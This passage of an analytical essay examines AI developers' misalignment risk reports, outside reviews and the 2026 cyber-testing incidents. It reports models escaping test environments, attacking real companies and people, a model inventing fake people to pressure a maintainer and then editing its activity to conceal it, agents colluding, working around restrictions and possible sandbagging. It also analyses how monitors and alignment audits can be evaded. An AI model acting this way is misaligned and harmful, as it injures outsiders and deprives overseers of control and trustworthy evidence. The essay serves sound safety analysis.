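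| Pathway | Misaligned actions needed | Reassurance from alignment evidence | Other moderate or strong factors, apart from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread deliberate underperformance in safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Little reliance on AI alone for this research |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | |
| Hidden flaws in code that help future misaligned models | Rare, complex | Moderate | Ordinary security |
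| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate in both respects | Strong | |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Rare, simple | Moderate | |
| Escape to outside servers and independent operation | Rare, complex | Moderate | Limited harm, security, limited capability |
| Unauthorised long-term operation inside the company | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Limited capability |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Limited use and access |
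| Distorting decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Limited use and access |

Deliberate underperformance in safety research illustrates the argument. A model could easily write one bad piece of code, but to cause a catastrophe it would have to underperform very often, without its safety research seeming worse than its other work would lead people to expect. Anthropic had found no sign of goals that would drive such persistent behaviour. People also still took part in all the critical research, so Anthropic expected that selective underperformance would at most triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard.

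The three claims help least with leaks, because a model could do serious damage with one simple action. Anthropic ran 11 test scenarios ten times each, and Opus 4 leaked nothing. If those 110 runs were independent and representative, the upper limit on the true leak rate would still be about 2.7% at 95% confidence. Anthropic considered this pathway the least well mitigated of the nine, but also the furthest from a catastrophe.

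In the escape pathway, the model's inclination at each stage depends on what has already happened. Opus 4 attempted to escape only in unusual tests where it became convinced, over many turns, that escaping was ethically right. But in tests that placed it on an outside server with altered instructions, it was very likely to keep pursuing the goals in those instructions, and it didn't seem to regard its unauthorised operation as a problem. A separate alignment score based on its low rate of escape attempts would therefore underestimate the probability that it continues operating without authorisation once it is outside.

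### How the claims support one another

Anthropic often uses the model's limited abilities as indirect support for other parts of its safety case. A model that can't hide its reasoning on complex tasks would struggle to deceive an alignment audit or evade monitoring, so the claim that the model is bad at acting covertly supports both the alignment finding and the safeguards. If that claim is wrong, the arguments from capability, alignment and safeguards all become weaker.

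A sandbagging model could make the claim look true when it isn't. Anthropic replies that it worked hard to train Opus 4 to be reliable, which would have made sandbagging difficult, and that the model's performance fits a gradual trend across earlier models. If Opus 4 were sandbagging, models would have had to go quickly from unreliable to both reliable and able to fake unreliability. The trend is useful evidence because Opus 4 had no influence over earlier models' scores. It will be less useful if a future model improves suddenly.

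Anthropic also lists circumstances that would cast doubt on whether its conclusions apply to a new model. One is an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 rate, because a model that much more capable might get past the same alignment audit. Another is a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage-skill tests. Much like assumptions between modules, these conditions specify when a change in capability would invalidate evidence about inclination. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met its conditions, but that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

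### What the reviewers found

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the pilot report, with access to evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Both agreed that the risk was very low but had doubts about some of the reasoning and evidence. Bowman says the internal team checked the facts, analysed many of the results independently, and disagreed with some of the framing. The report's writers largely agreed with the two reviews but didn't endorse every concern.

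In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that each of the nine pathways added little risk and that together they were enough to support a conclusion about sabotage as a whole. It agreed with the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the claims about covert capability and stable goals. The final review lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

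Two of the significant issues arise because METR thinks a model might be able to hide a misaligned goal or recognise a test without writing anything down. Either could be simple enough to become a habit in training, and Anthropic's claim covers only complex tasks. If Opus 4 could do these things without written reasoning, its failures on complicated deception tasks would be little evidence that it couldn't hide its goals, and the alignment audit could be less reliable than Anthropic believed. Monitoring would also be less reliable, to the extent that it depends on reading the model's reasoning.

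Training that puts pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to leave out harmful thoughts without giving up the harmful behaviour. METR had a specific reason to worry about this. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure in its training had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic blamed internal miscommunication for the error, revised the report and has moved away from the practice in newer models.

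METR still considered such a hidden problem unlikely, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had not caused similar problems. Those reasons will be weaker for more capable models. METR also had to take much of the information on trust. It managed to interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's remaining significant issue was with how Anthropic judged the difficulty of each pathway. METR asked why sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be as complex as Anthropic said, since the difficulty depends on the company's precautions. METR wrote that without any precautions, current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage. A rating like "complex" therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and a developer would have to revise it after giving the model more access.

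METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would gain little by seeming less capable than it was. Anthropic had reasoned that a model that appeared unreliable would lose access and opportunities. METR answered that a patient model might accept that loss to mislead researchers about longer-term trends, which Anthropic also uses as evidence against sandbagging.

### What the pathway method gains and assumes

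Assessing each pathway to harm separately lets a developer match the evidence to the harm. The same alignment finding is strong evidence against sabotage that takes thousands of bad actions, but only moderate evidence against sabotage that takes one. A general argument that "the model is aligned" would hide that difference.

The exercise can also uncover shared causes. Bowman mentions an untracked problem with file permissions that turned out to matter in two or three pathways. The whole project took about six months, and the team gathered information from hundreds of people.

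Outsiders can also test a single pathway without settling whether a model is safe in general. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. The result bears directly on two of Anthropic's nine pathways, though a model that recognised it was being tested could have behaved better than it would in real work.

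But nine pathways don't amount to nine independent arguments. The claim that Opus 4 lacks stable dangerous goals supports the case against every one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor is 95% sure of this claim. Each pathway has a 0.1% chance of leading to severe harm if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false, and no two pathways happen together. An assessor who takes the claim for granted gets a total of 0.9%. The correct figure is

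95% × (9 × 0.1%) + 5% × (9 × 2%) ≈ 1.8%

About half the risk comes from the 5% chance that the shared claim is false. This is easy to miss when assessing the pathways one at a time, because that chance adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk from each. A developer could reduce the total risk more by checking the shared claim than by adding precautions to any one pathway.

The method's biggest assumption is that the listed pathways are representative. Anthropic doesn't claim that its list is complete, but it says that a strong case against all nine pathways would give reasonably high assurance overall, because nearly all the risk in question would pass through one of them or through something similar that the same evidence addresses. The team kept revising the list until it was reasonably confident of this, and METR agreed. These people know the company's systems well, but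 their judgement could still be wrong. Rasmussen's team also knew reactors well, and its draft wrongly concluded that fires were not an important cause of accidents.

Precautions make gaps in the list of pathways matter more. Suppose the listed pathways account for 90% of the original risk, and precautions remove 99% of that risk but don't reduce the other 10%. About 11% of the original risk remains, and more than nine tenths of it comes from unlisted pathways. If the same precautions also removed 90% of the unlisted risk, less than 2% of the original would remain. So the case depends heavily on Anthropic's further claim that its evidence covers dangers it didn't foresee. Evidence about the model's goals and general abilities can cover such dangers more easily than a safeguard designed for one pathway can.

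A safety argument can list a pathway and still miss a danger within it. METR, for example, thought Anthropic paid too little attention to the possibility that a model would steer safety researchers towards the wrong questions, rather than spoil their experiments. Anthropic also left out threats in which people's harmful intentions are central, so the pilot report doesn't cover a malicious person who takes advantage of a model's misalignment.

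Anthropic also has no formal way to combine its evidence. It labels each factor weak, moderate or strong, and says that it doesn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, an outside commentary, praises the attempt to say how strong each piece of evidence is, but finds that the approach leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Its author doubts that such an imprecise process could give much confidence about a model that might be trying to manipulate the results. The labels would be the same whether two "moderate" factors against a pathway were nearly independent or both depended on the model putting its intentions into words.

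## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic kept revising its method in 2026 because each new model made some of the pilot report's arguments harder to repeat. In February, it relied on a short list of claims about one model. By August, it expressed misalignment risk as a formula, which makes it easier to find assumptions that support several parts of the argument.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published on 10 February, makes four general claims and considers eight pathways. The first claim is that models Anthropic trains in its usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across situations. The second is that the alignment assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and the third is that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the assessment. The third claim supports the second, since a clean result means little if the model could have faked it, but it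 does not address how much harm the model could do. The company-wide risk report that Anthropic published the same month begins with the same claims.

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, but found several of its subclaims weak. A conclusion can hold despite weak subclaims when a model's limitations leave a wide margin for error, but that margin was narrower for Anthropic's next model.

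### Attempt and success

Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6, especially at hacking. Anthropic decided against a general release and offered the model to selected partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Staff had been using an early version internally since 24 February.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, divides the risk in two. For the model to cause harm through one of the pathways, it has to attempt a harmful action and the attempt has to succeed:

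P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Anthropic calls its assessments of these two probabilities the pillars of its overall estimate. The alignment pillar covers how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt any of the harmful actions, and the monitoring and security pillar covers how likely it is to get away with them.

Limited capability is no longer a separate main argument in Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be able to do everything the pathways require if it has enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The model also has the access it would need for most of the harmful actions. Anthropic therefore relies on the narrower claim that the model can't do these things covertly and reliably without practice.

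The model's limited ability to conceal its goals and actions supports both parts of Anthropic's argument. The alignment assessment found no hidden goals. Anthropic considers that the model may have none, that it may have hidden them, or that the assessment may never have created the conditions that bring them out. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to have hidden them because it is poor at keeping secrets. Anthropic also expects its monitors to notice most harmful attempts because the model is poor at acting without leaving signs.

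In tests of covert ability, Mythos Preview did somewhat better than earlier models but still seldom succeeded. Anthropic has only moderate confidence in either conclusion, for the same reasons in both cases, including the possibility that the model sandbagged. If the tests understated its covert ability, the model is more likely to be misaligned than Anthropic believes and also more likely to succeed.

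The second probability in the formula is hard to estimate for a related reason. It should describe a model that has passed the alignment assessment and is now attempting something harmful. Such a model is probably better at hiding its intentions than the tests suggested, so it should also be more likely to evade the monitors. An assessor who estimates the strength of the monitoring before considering such a model will underestimate that likelihood.

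The two pillars also share evidence from monitoring. Because Mythos Preview may recognise tests, Anthropic sensibly relies heavily on records of the model's real work inside the company. But if the monitors overlook some kind of misbehaviour, Anthropic will underestimate how often the model attempts it and overestimate the chance of stopping it.

One exercise shows that one pillar can fail while another works. Anthropic trained a model to start adding flaws to code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. Monitoring caught this behavior, but the alignment audit missed it, although audits had succeeded in all three earlier exercises of this kind. However, the researchers had not trained the model to conceal its actions, so the exercise provides little evidence about a model with strong covert ability.

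Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a critique of the inference that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. "Coherent misalignment" was Anthropic's earlier term for roughly what it now calls "pervasive misalignment". Redwood also argues that the quality of current assessments isn't critical yet, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On that view, Anthropic's conclusion could be right even if the assessment is weak evidence for it, but developers could not use the same argument for much stronger models.

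### Better aligned but riskier

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on nearly every measure. It still rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

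Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one. But staff give it five times as many tasks in which misbehaviour could matter, and each failure does three times as much damage because the model is more skilled and has more access. Expected harm is then 0.5 × 5 × 3, or 7.5 times what it was.

These factors are linked. Staff gave Mythos Preview wider access and checked on it less often partly because it seemed so reliable and well aligned. A better-aligned model can therefore be less likely to misbehave on each task but able to do more harm when it does. An assessor who credits the model for its good behaviour without accounting for the extra access will underestimate the risk.

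The model is known to occasionally ignore instructions or common sense to get past a technical obstacle that blocks a task. It usually does so openly. Anthropic found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 1 in 500,000 of its outputs. The severe incidents all involved earlier versions, before some of the most effective corrective training. Anthropic has no evidence that a hidden goal causes this behavior, but it accepts that an extreme workaround could do lasting damage, for example by leaving a permanent security hole.

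Anthropic also became less confident in its evidence. The improvement over Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases, so experience with earlier models was less informative. A technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the code that assigned rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. METR had warned about this kind of training pressure in its review of the pilot. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed the model's reasoning much, but says the error may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

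Anthropic concluded that maintaining its existing safeguards would not be enough to keep risk low. If a much more capable model had the same observed tendencies as Mythos Preview, it would probably rate that model as riskier, so the safeguards have to improve faster as capabilities grow.

### Two of the six pathways

The April update covers six pathways, all inside Anthropic, because Anthropic had not made the model generally available. For each pathway, Anthropic lists reasons why the model probably wouldn't attempt the harm and reasons why an attempt might fail. It rates each reason as weak or moderate. In the 2025 pilot, it had rated the alignment evidence as strong for three pathways.

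| | Widespread underperformance in safety research | Lasting unauthorised operation inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the model would do | Perform worse than it could on many safety tasks | Run a copy of itself, or a client with special access, outside the usual safeguards |
| Why it may not attempt this | Moderate: underperformance on a harmful scale would probably have shown up already. Weak: training on similar tasks rewards good work | Weak: no goal that would motivate this appeared, but it might help with some tasks. Moderate: no sign that the model would use the access harmfully |
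| Why an attempt may fail | Moderate: people check important results. Weak: monitoring | Weak: monitoring. Weak: staff may notice unexplained use of computing power |

Underperformance is hard for monitors to detect because each instance can look like an ordinary mistake, and a model may not need written reasoning for a simple decision to do poor work. As in the pilot, Anthropic is more reassured by the scale of underperformance needed to spoil the research, since researchers who use the model every day would probably notice it. Detection becomes more likely as the harm increases, so in this case the dependence between the two reduces the risk.

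Human review also limits the damage, though less than it did in 2025. Anthropic now expects that selective underperformance could quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, up from triple in the pilot report. It expects human review to offer less protection as models become more reliable, because people will check the models' work less.

In the second pathway, even one successful launch of an unauthorised copy could have serious consequences, and the model wouldn't need a malign goal to attempt it. It might start a copy to get around a permission or a limit on how often it can use a service, much as it already works around other obstacles. Anthropic therefore considers the evidence against an attempt weak, and it relies more on the lack of any sign that the copy would go on to cause harm. Even if the attempt began as a shortcut, the copy would be operating without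 safeguards, and an assessor would need to know how it would behave without them.

### When opportunity and inclination coincide

Anthropic worries less about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment, partly because a model that is misaligned only in rare situations can do harm only if one of those situations also happens to be a good opportunity for it. A pervasively misaligned model will be misaligned whenever such an opportunity arises.

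Anthropic expects that a model will rarely have both a good opportunity to carry out a harmful task and the inclination to do so, but it adds that there may be "some reason to expect correlation" between the two.

Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 triggers misalignment and 1 in 1,000 offers a good opportunity for serious harm. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 1 situation in a million. If a tenth of the good opportunities trigger misalignment, they coincide in 1 situation in 10,000, 100 times as often. The model would still be misaligned in only 1 situation in 1,000, so measuring how often it misbehaves overall would not reveal the difference.

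Mythos Preview is known to break rules when a restriction keeps it from finishing a task. This suggests how misalignment and dangerous capability could be related, because breaking a restriction does the most damage when the restriction protects something important.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's August report, which keeps the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Context-dependent misalignment could appear when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. It would then be rare in tests but common when it mattered, so it might be *more* dangerous than the pervasive kind.

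### A formula for misalignment risk

Anthropic published its second company-wide risk report of the year on 14 August. It covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, whose headline refers to a separate lapse disclosed in the same report. The misalignment section covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model known only as Model 2. It restores two pathways that the April update left out: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

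Anthropic now defines misalignment as a property of a single computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution Anthropic has written for its models. This definition excludes honest mistakes but includes hidden scheming, even if the output looks harmless. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all misaligned computations that remains after safeguards.

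Anthropic first sets aside misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately engineers, and harm through routes other than its eight pathways. It divides the rest into three kinds:

- known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think its models probably have;
- unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive;
- unknown severe misalignment that is context-dependent.

For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors:

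Risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The first factor depends mostly on the model's inclinations, the second on its capabilities and access, and the third on the safeguards. The risks from the three kinds add up to the total for the eight pathways.

As thezvi points out, these equations are true by definition, and nobody knows how to measure most of the terms. Anthropic gives verbal ratings instead of numbers. Like a fault tree, the formula is still useful without probability estimates, because an assessor can use it to check whether more than one factor rests on the same assumption.

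### The eight claims

Anthropic supports its ratings with eight claims:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this than of Claim 3.
5. Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from unknown context-dependent misalignment.
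6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight pathways are sufficient for assessing the risk.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Claims 2 to 6 fill in the formula as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
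| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Claim 4 treats this together with harm | Low, taking both factors together (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misalignment it has seen comes from trying too hard to finish a task, which is concerning but not catastrophic. For Claim 3, it notes that earlier models with similar training showed no severe pervasive misalignment, and thinks it would have noticed if they had. In its experiments, researchers produced pervasively misaligned models only by training them to be misaligned, and the results weren't subtle. Anthropic also thinks that severe misalignment would probably have appeared in training or in the alignment assessment.

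The arguments for claim 4 are weaker versions of the same ones, because rare misbehaviour is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models probably couldn't. The blogger thezvi thinks the claim is probably true, but that these arguments are little more than an appeal to the company's experience.

### Would a model attack more than once?

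The main argument for Claim 5 is a chain of four steps. It applies to reversible harm from use inside Anthropic, apart from widespread underperformance:

- A model that attempts something harmful will probably make several attempts.
- Many of them will probably happen where Anthropic is monitoring.
- Anthropic will probably detect at least one.
- It will then probably act in time to limit the harm.

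The conditional probabilities multiply, as they do for Carlsmith's premises. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, for example, the whole chain would have about a 66% chance.

Anthropic had already defended the first step in April with a short calculation. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it attacks exactly once is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, and it is then

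P(exactly one attack) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

Even if a model attacked at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, the chance of exactly one would be 44% with three opportunities and would fall towards 37% as the number of opportunities grew. The model would therefore be more likely to attack either never or at least twice. Anthropic thinks a real model would be unlikely to attack at precisely that rate.

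But this calculation doesn't establish the first step, which is about a model that attacks *at least once*. If there are many opportunities and *p* is 1/*n*, the model has a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. If it attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it attacks only once.

| Expected number of attacks | Chance that a model that attacks does so only once |
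|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 3% |

The first step is therefore sound for a model that is often inclined to attack, but Anthropic would probably detect that model anyway. The step is weakest for a model that is misaligned only in rare situations, which is one of the cases Claim 5 is meant to cover. A single attack may still involve many actions, any of which could alert a monitor, so the later steps don't depend entirely on repeated attacks.

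Another objection from thezvi is that Anthropic might see an instance of dangerous misalignment and not act on it. Anthropic already tolerates some misaligned behaviour because it looks like excessive eagerness to finish a task, and a more dangerous kind might not look different enough to stand out.

Anthropic thinks the most likely routes to irreversible harm are a model copying itself to outside servers or operating without authorisation inside the company. It expects to mitigate both before they lead to catastrophe. The blogger is unconvinced, particularly about an escape by Model 2, and thinks Anthropic needs better arguments that it could stop one.

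### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Many of the other claims depend on Claim 1, although it doesn't correspond to a factor in the formula. Anthropic defines covert capabilities as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate its models and to limit the harm they do. Evaluation supports the estimate of how likely misalignment is to occur, and how well harm is limited determines the fraction left unmitigated. Strong covert capability would therefore worsen two of the three factors.

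The effect on the first factor is easy to see in an illustrative example. Suppose the chance of severe pervasive misalignment is 5% before the alignment assessment, and an aligned model always gets a clean result. If the model has weak covert capability, a misaligned version would get a clean result 10% of the time. If it has strong covert capability, the figure is 90%. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment is

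- 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5% with weak covert capability
- 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5% with strong covert capability

The same clean result cuts the risk by nearly a factor of ten in one case and hardly changes it in the other.

The next example combines this effect with the effect on safeguards. Its figures are illustrative, and the amount of harm is the same in both cases.

| | Strong covert capability (5% likely) | No strong covert capability (95% likely) | Average |
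|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that misalignment occurs | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0195 |
| Fraction of harm left unmitigated | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0875 |
| Product of the two | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 |

The correct average is 5% × 0.16 + 95% × 0.0005, or about 0.0085. If one team reports the average probability of misalignment and another reports the average fraction left unmitigated, multiplying their figures gives 0.0195 × 0.0875, or about 0.0017, which is about a fifth of the correct average. Both teams' figures are correct, but their product is too low because the probability of misalignment and the unmitigated fraction are both high in the same 5% of cases.

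An assessor who assumes that Claim 1 is true will get 0.0005, which is about 17 times too low. Expected harm could also depend on covert capability, since a model that can hide for longer may do more damage. If harm is three times as great with strong covert capability, multiplying the averages of all three factors gives a result about 13 times too low.

About 94% of the risk in the example comes from the 5% chance of strong covert capability. Better evidence that reduced this chance from 5% to 2.5% would cut the total risk by about 47%. Perfecting the safeguards for models without strong covert capability would cut it by less than 6%.

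Anthropic gives no numbers, so it avoids the mistake of multiplying such averages. It also acknowledges the shared assumption. According to thezvi, Anthropic lists Claim 1 in the August report among the points it worries it could be wrong about, and concedes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. But a reader who sees "very low" for one factor and "somewhat low" for another can't tell how much weight Anthropic gave to the case in which both ratings are wrong.

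The blogger thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts some of the evidence, because it comes from evaluations that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and deliberately fail. Test recognition might also change an aligned model's results only slightly but completely hide a dangerous model's misalignment. An average measurement of its effect would then understate the danger.

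Claim 6 concerns safeguards against pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic says only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to catch it, and thezvi argues that they are unlikely to, because such misalignment would already have escaped detection in training, in the alignment assessment and in daily use. The argument that this kind of risk is low therefore depends mostly on Claim 3, that the misalignment is very unlikely to occur.

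### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk changed only once during these months, despite a large increase in capability. It was "very low" for Mythos Preview in April and for Mythos 5 in June. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally gave the rating as "low", but on 25 June Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August report.

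Anthropic thought its eight claims supported a rating of "very low" for its eight pathways, but it chose the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain. A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, keeps the higher rating. In it, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic therefore raised the rating to allow for doubt about the whole argument, not because it had raised its estimate for one particular factor.

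This seems a reasonable way to treat a common cause that nobody can quantify. It resembles Littlewood and Rushby's suggestion to add a separate probability, C, for doubts that would undermine both channels of a protection system. But Anthropic doesn't state how large its allowance is or what evidence would justify removing it. thezvi notes that the total could hardly have stayed at "very low" anyway, because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low".

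The incidents also show that misbehaviour can go unnoticed without any covert capability. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

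Anthropic had acknowledged in its April update that its main automated monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. It kept records that it could investigate later, but only if someone decided to look. Claim 1 could therefore be true and the monitoring could still fail, because a model can go undetected without hiding anything when no monitor is running.

The monitoring gap affects more than one factor. In the illustrative example, if poor monitoring coverage raises the unmitigated fraction from 0.05 to 0.3 for models without strong covert capability, the average product rises from 0.0085 to 0.0109. But Anthropic had also treated the lack of observed severe misbehaviour as evidence that severe misalignment is rare, and gaps in monitoring weaken that evidence. If the probability of misalignment for these models also rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the average product reaches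 about 0.022, more than two and a half times the original figure.

The August report also discloses further cases in which training put pressure on models' written reasoning, and a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. These disclosures, too, concern evidence that several claims share. The training pressure makes it harder to rely on the written reasoning as evidence for Claim 1, and the unmonitored agents weaken the case for Claim 5. Both are errors by the developer, so an assessment that looks only for deception by the model could miss them.

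### What the eight pathways leave out

Claim 7 is necessary for the rest of the argument because the other claims mostly concern harm through the eight pathways. Anthropic defends its list of pathways much as it defended the pilot's, though it had admitted in April that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks.

The blogger thezvi considers the eight pathways useful but not sufficient, partly because Anthropic prepared its defences with them in mind. An argument that works against dangers a company has planned for may not work against others. The blogger compares this to machine learning, where researchers judge a system on examples they held back during development. A fairer test of Claim 7 would be to have outsiders propose new pathways and then check whether the existing arguments already cover them.

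The focus on deliberate sabotage may also be too narrow. thezvi argues that much of the harm in OpenAI's 2026 incidents, including damage to its training process, was incidental. A model could likewise corrupt safety research while pursuing something else, without having that as a goal. Anthropic's threat model formally includes harmful side effects of misaligned actions, and the April update considered several. But many of its arguments against particular pathways rely on the model lacking a goal that would motivate the harm, which is less reassuring when the harm doesn't require such a goal.

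The blogger Thezvi came away with a moderately more favourable view of Anthropic because the company disclosed alarming facts that it could have kept private. Thezvi's most frequent complaint is that Anthropic concedes a weakness in one part of the August report and then leaves the affected conclusion unchanged. Thezvi also thinks the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the report, should do so next time.

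## The 2026 cyber-testing incidents

In routine tests of hacking skill, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were supposed to break into practice targets, but some attacked real people and companies. These incidents made Anthropic less certain about its August risk report. Each was a real example of a joint hazard because it combined a dangerous ability with a willingness to use it on outsiders, though none caused catastrophic harm.

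### What happened

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July 2026, reporting that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the prompts in this and similar incidents asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

Anthropic then searched its records and reported three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the company found only in August. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, where the model had to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI found its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

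Anthropic and AISI had both switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.

| Model | What the prompt said about the internet | How the model got access | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, one run) | There was no access | Left open by mistake | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
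| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, four runs) | There was no access | Left open by mistake | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account |
| Internal research model (Anthropic, one run) | There was no access | Left open by mistake | Broke into one outside organisation's system and downloaded files |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, one run) | There was no access | Left open by mistake | Took control of an outside system and read one person's personal information |
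| Mythos 5 (nine runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (one run), tested by AISI | Nothing against using it | Opened by design | Tried to get malicious code into a real software project, among other actions; AISI found no resulting harm |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | Not reported | The model broke out | Broke into Hugging Face |

In AISI's most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI says that attempts nearly succeeded in several cases, and that alert people stopped them rather than a technical barrier.

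Anthropic says the models in its own four incidents never tried to hide evidence or work with other agents. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 did both. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

### The incidents on a fault tree

The following tree covers serious harm to outsiders during a cyber test.

- Serious harm to outsiders (AND)
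  - Able: the model has strong hacking skills
  - Attempts: the model attacks something outside the exercise
  - Connected (OR)
    - Someone leaves internet access open by mistake
    - Someone opens it by design
    - The model breaks out
  - Not stopped (AND)
    - Filters are off
    - Nobody is watching as the test runs
    - The outsiders' own defences fail

In Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, every event on the tree happened, though the last happened only in part. The maintainer rejected the code AISI's agent submitted, and the public software repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies that were deliberately checking new software. In the other three Anthropic incidents, the outsiders' defences did less to limit the damage.

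The attempts did not require a hidden goal. AISI concludes that its agents were trying to complete the task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. An assessor who looked only for long-term scheming would have underestimated the probability of "attempts".

A cyber test makes several of these events likely at once. The model must be skilled, it is instructed to attack something, and the test can hardly run with the filters on. Anthropic later replayed three of its incidents through the filters of its released models. The filters would have blocked all three, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of instructions, probably because the instructions describe an attack, so they would have blocked the legitimate exercise too. Because cyber tests bring these conditions together, multiplying the conditions' rates across all of a company's AI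 use would greatly understate how often they coincide.

Tasks that seemed impossible were another shared cause. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This doesn't explain every case, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

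Giving the model a working way to end its task might have prevented at least one incident. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

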